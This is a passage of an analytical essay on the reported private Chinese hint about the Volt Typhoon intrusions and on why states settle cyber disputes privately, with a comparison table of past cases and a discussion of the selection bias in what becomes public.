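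Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's senior cyber official, replied with remarks about American military support for Taiwan. According to *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article, Wang indicated that the hacks resulted from this support. Neither Wang nor any colleague said directly that China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

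The article appeared in April 2025, four months after the meeting, and relied on anonymous sources. Others soon repeated it, including Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, and Paganini (2025), in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. Both quoted the Journal, so their posts are not independent confirmation, and their headlines were firmer than the account itself.

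Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the story "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). Yet he said in the same statement that China had told the United States on various occasions that it must not use cyber issues to interfere in China's affairs or use Taiwan to contain China. Lin also mentioned China's objections to US-Taiwan military cooperation on cyber matters.

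Wang probably did raise Taiwan, but it is disputed whether Wang offered it as the reason for the hacking. The listeners had just accused China of sabotage, so they might have mistaken a complaint about American help for Taiwan's cyber forces for an explanation of motive. But several experienced officials were in the room, and most of them understood Wang to be explaining the hacking. Their interpretation is more likely to be right, though Wang's exact words are not public.

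Wang had given a public version in January, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei Takes an Interview* (2025). Wang rejected American accusations, saying they were made "without providing any evidence", and accused the United States of attacking Chinese telecommunications, finance and transport. Wang also said that China had told the Americans which of its infrastructure it classed as critical. Much like Joe Biden's list of 16 sectors, this disclosed a country's priorities, but it drew far less attention.

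### Why hint in private?

If the Americans understood Wang correctly, his remarks linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to the US decision on whether to defend Taiwan. The Americans learned little about who was behind the intrusions, since Washington had already publicly blamed Beijing. But they had doubted whether Xi knew, and Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne told the Journal that a Chinese official would make such an acknowledgement only on instructions from the top of Xi's government. If Cary is right, the Americans could infer from the hint that Xi did know.

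A public admission would have conveyed all this more clearly, but Washington would have found it much harder to ignore. Suppose retaliating would do the United States 6 points of harm by risking escalation. Ignoring an open admission might do the president 10 points of political harm at home, while ignoring a private hint would do only 2. The president would then retaliate after the admission but not after the hint. Beijing can therefore deliver its warning privately without provoking the retaliation that a public admission would bring.

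Wang's hint also named no network or flaw, so American engineers could not use it to find the hackers. He had little need to prove the threat by revealing an exploit, because the Americans had already found enough intrusions to take it seriously.

The timing may have been deliberate. Biden had only weeks left in office, but Donald Trump's transition team received a detailed summary. Cary thought Beijing might have wanted to send the next administration a more direct signal about Taiwan.

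A listener may miss a hint or hear one that nobody intended, as may have happened with Arthur Dean's remarks about inspections in 1962. Hints are also a poor basis for an agreement. The Americans could not quote Wang's words back to China as a commitment, and once the story leaked, Beijing's official position was a flat denial.

The intrusions continued. In October 2026 researchers at Lumen Technologies described how Volt Typhoon had used a changing series of hijacked routers and other devices since late 2023. The hackers could build a new chain of devices in under two minutes, and the researchers had notified hundreds of victims, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). A month earlier, *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, had concluded that American efforts at deterrence had not changed China's behaviour. Wang had not offered to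 stop the intrusions, so their continuation doesn't mean that the hint failed. If the aim was to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, it has not been tested.

### Why did only one set of talks produce a promise?

| | Who was probably responsible | Who admitted it, and to whom | Visible result in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | The United States and Israel | Unnamed officials, to reporters | Help for Iran against future sabotage |
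| The hotels | Israel | Nobody | None |
| Commercial theft | Chinese army units and other groups | Nobody | A public pledge and regular meetings |
| Volt Typhoon | China | Wang, perhaps, to American officials | None |

The governments treated ordinary spying as expected. The Iran talks continued after the discovery in the hotels, and the 2015 understanding allowed espionage for national security. In Geneva the Americans also raised Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had let spies listen to senior politicians' calls. They largely set it aside to concentrate on Volt Typhoon, because the United States does similar spying itself.

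China's different responses in 2015 and 2024 probably had more to do with what it was asked to give up than with who was listening. In 2015, commercial theft by army officers was already a nuisance to Xi, and American sanctions would have spoiled a state visit. Beijing cares far more about Taiwan, and access to American infrastructure could be valuable in a war over the island. Washington would have needed a much larger threat or concession to get China to give up that access. The 2015 demand also came with public evidence and a specific penalty, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of what China was asked to give up.

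### The cases that nobody knows about

These cases are known because secrecy failed or a government wanted publicity. When a private bargain holds, nobody has much reason to disclose it. Suppose rivals hack each other during 100 negotiations and settle the matter privately in half of them. If historians learn of one in ten settlements and four in ten failures, they will know of 5 settlements and 20 failures. They would conclude that such talks fail 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

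Undiscovered hacking is missing too. Kaspersky found the infected hotels only because the same attackers had broken into its own network, which led it to search its customers' computers. Without that break-in, the Iran talks might appear not to have been bugged. Michael Horka, who led the research on Volt Typhoon's routers, warned against treating the findings as "a complete census" of the group's activity.

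Because some bargains and spying operations are missing from the record, private settlement looks less effective than it is and spying looks rarer. A delegation whose rival has read its instructions may think that it negotiated badly. Japan learned that its instructions had been read during the Washington Naval Conference only when Herbert Yardley published a book about it ten years later. Journalists revealed only in 2020 that American intelligence had read Egypt's messages during the 1978 Camp David talks, through encryption machines from a Swiss company that the CIA secretly owned.
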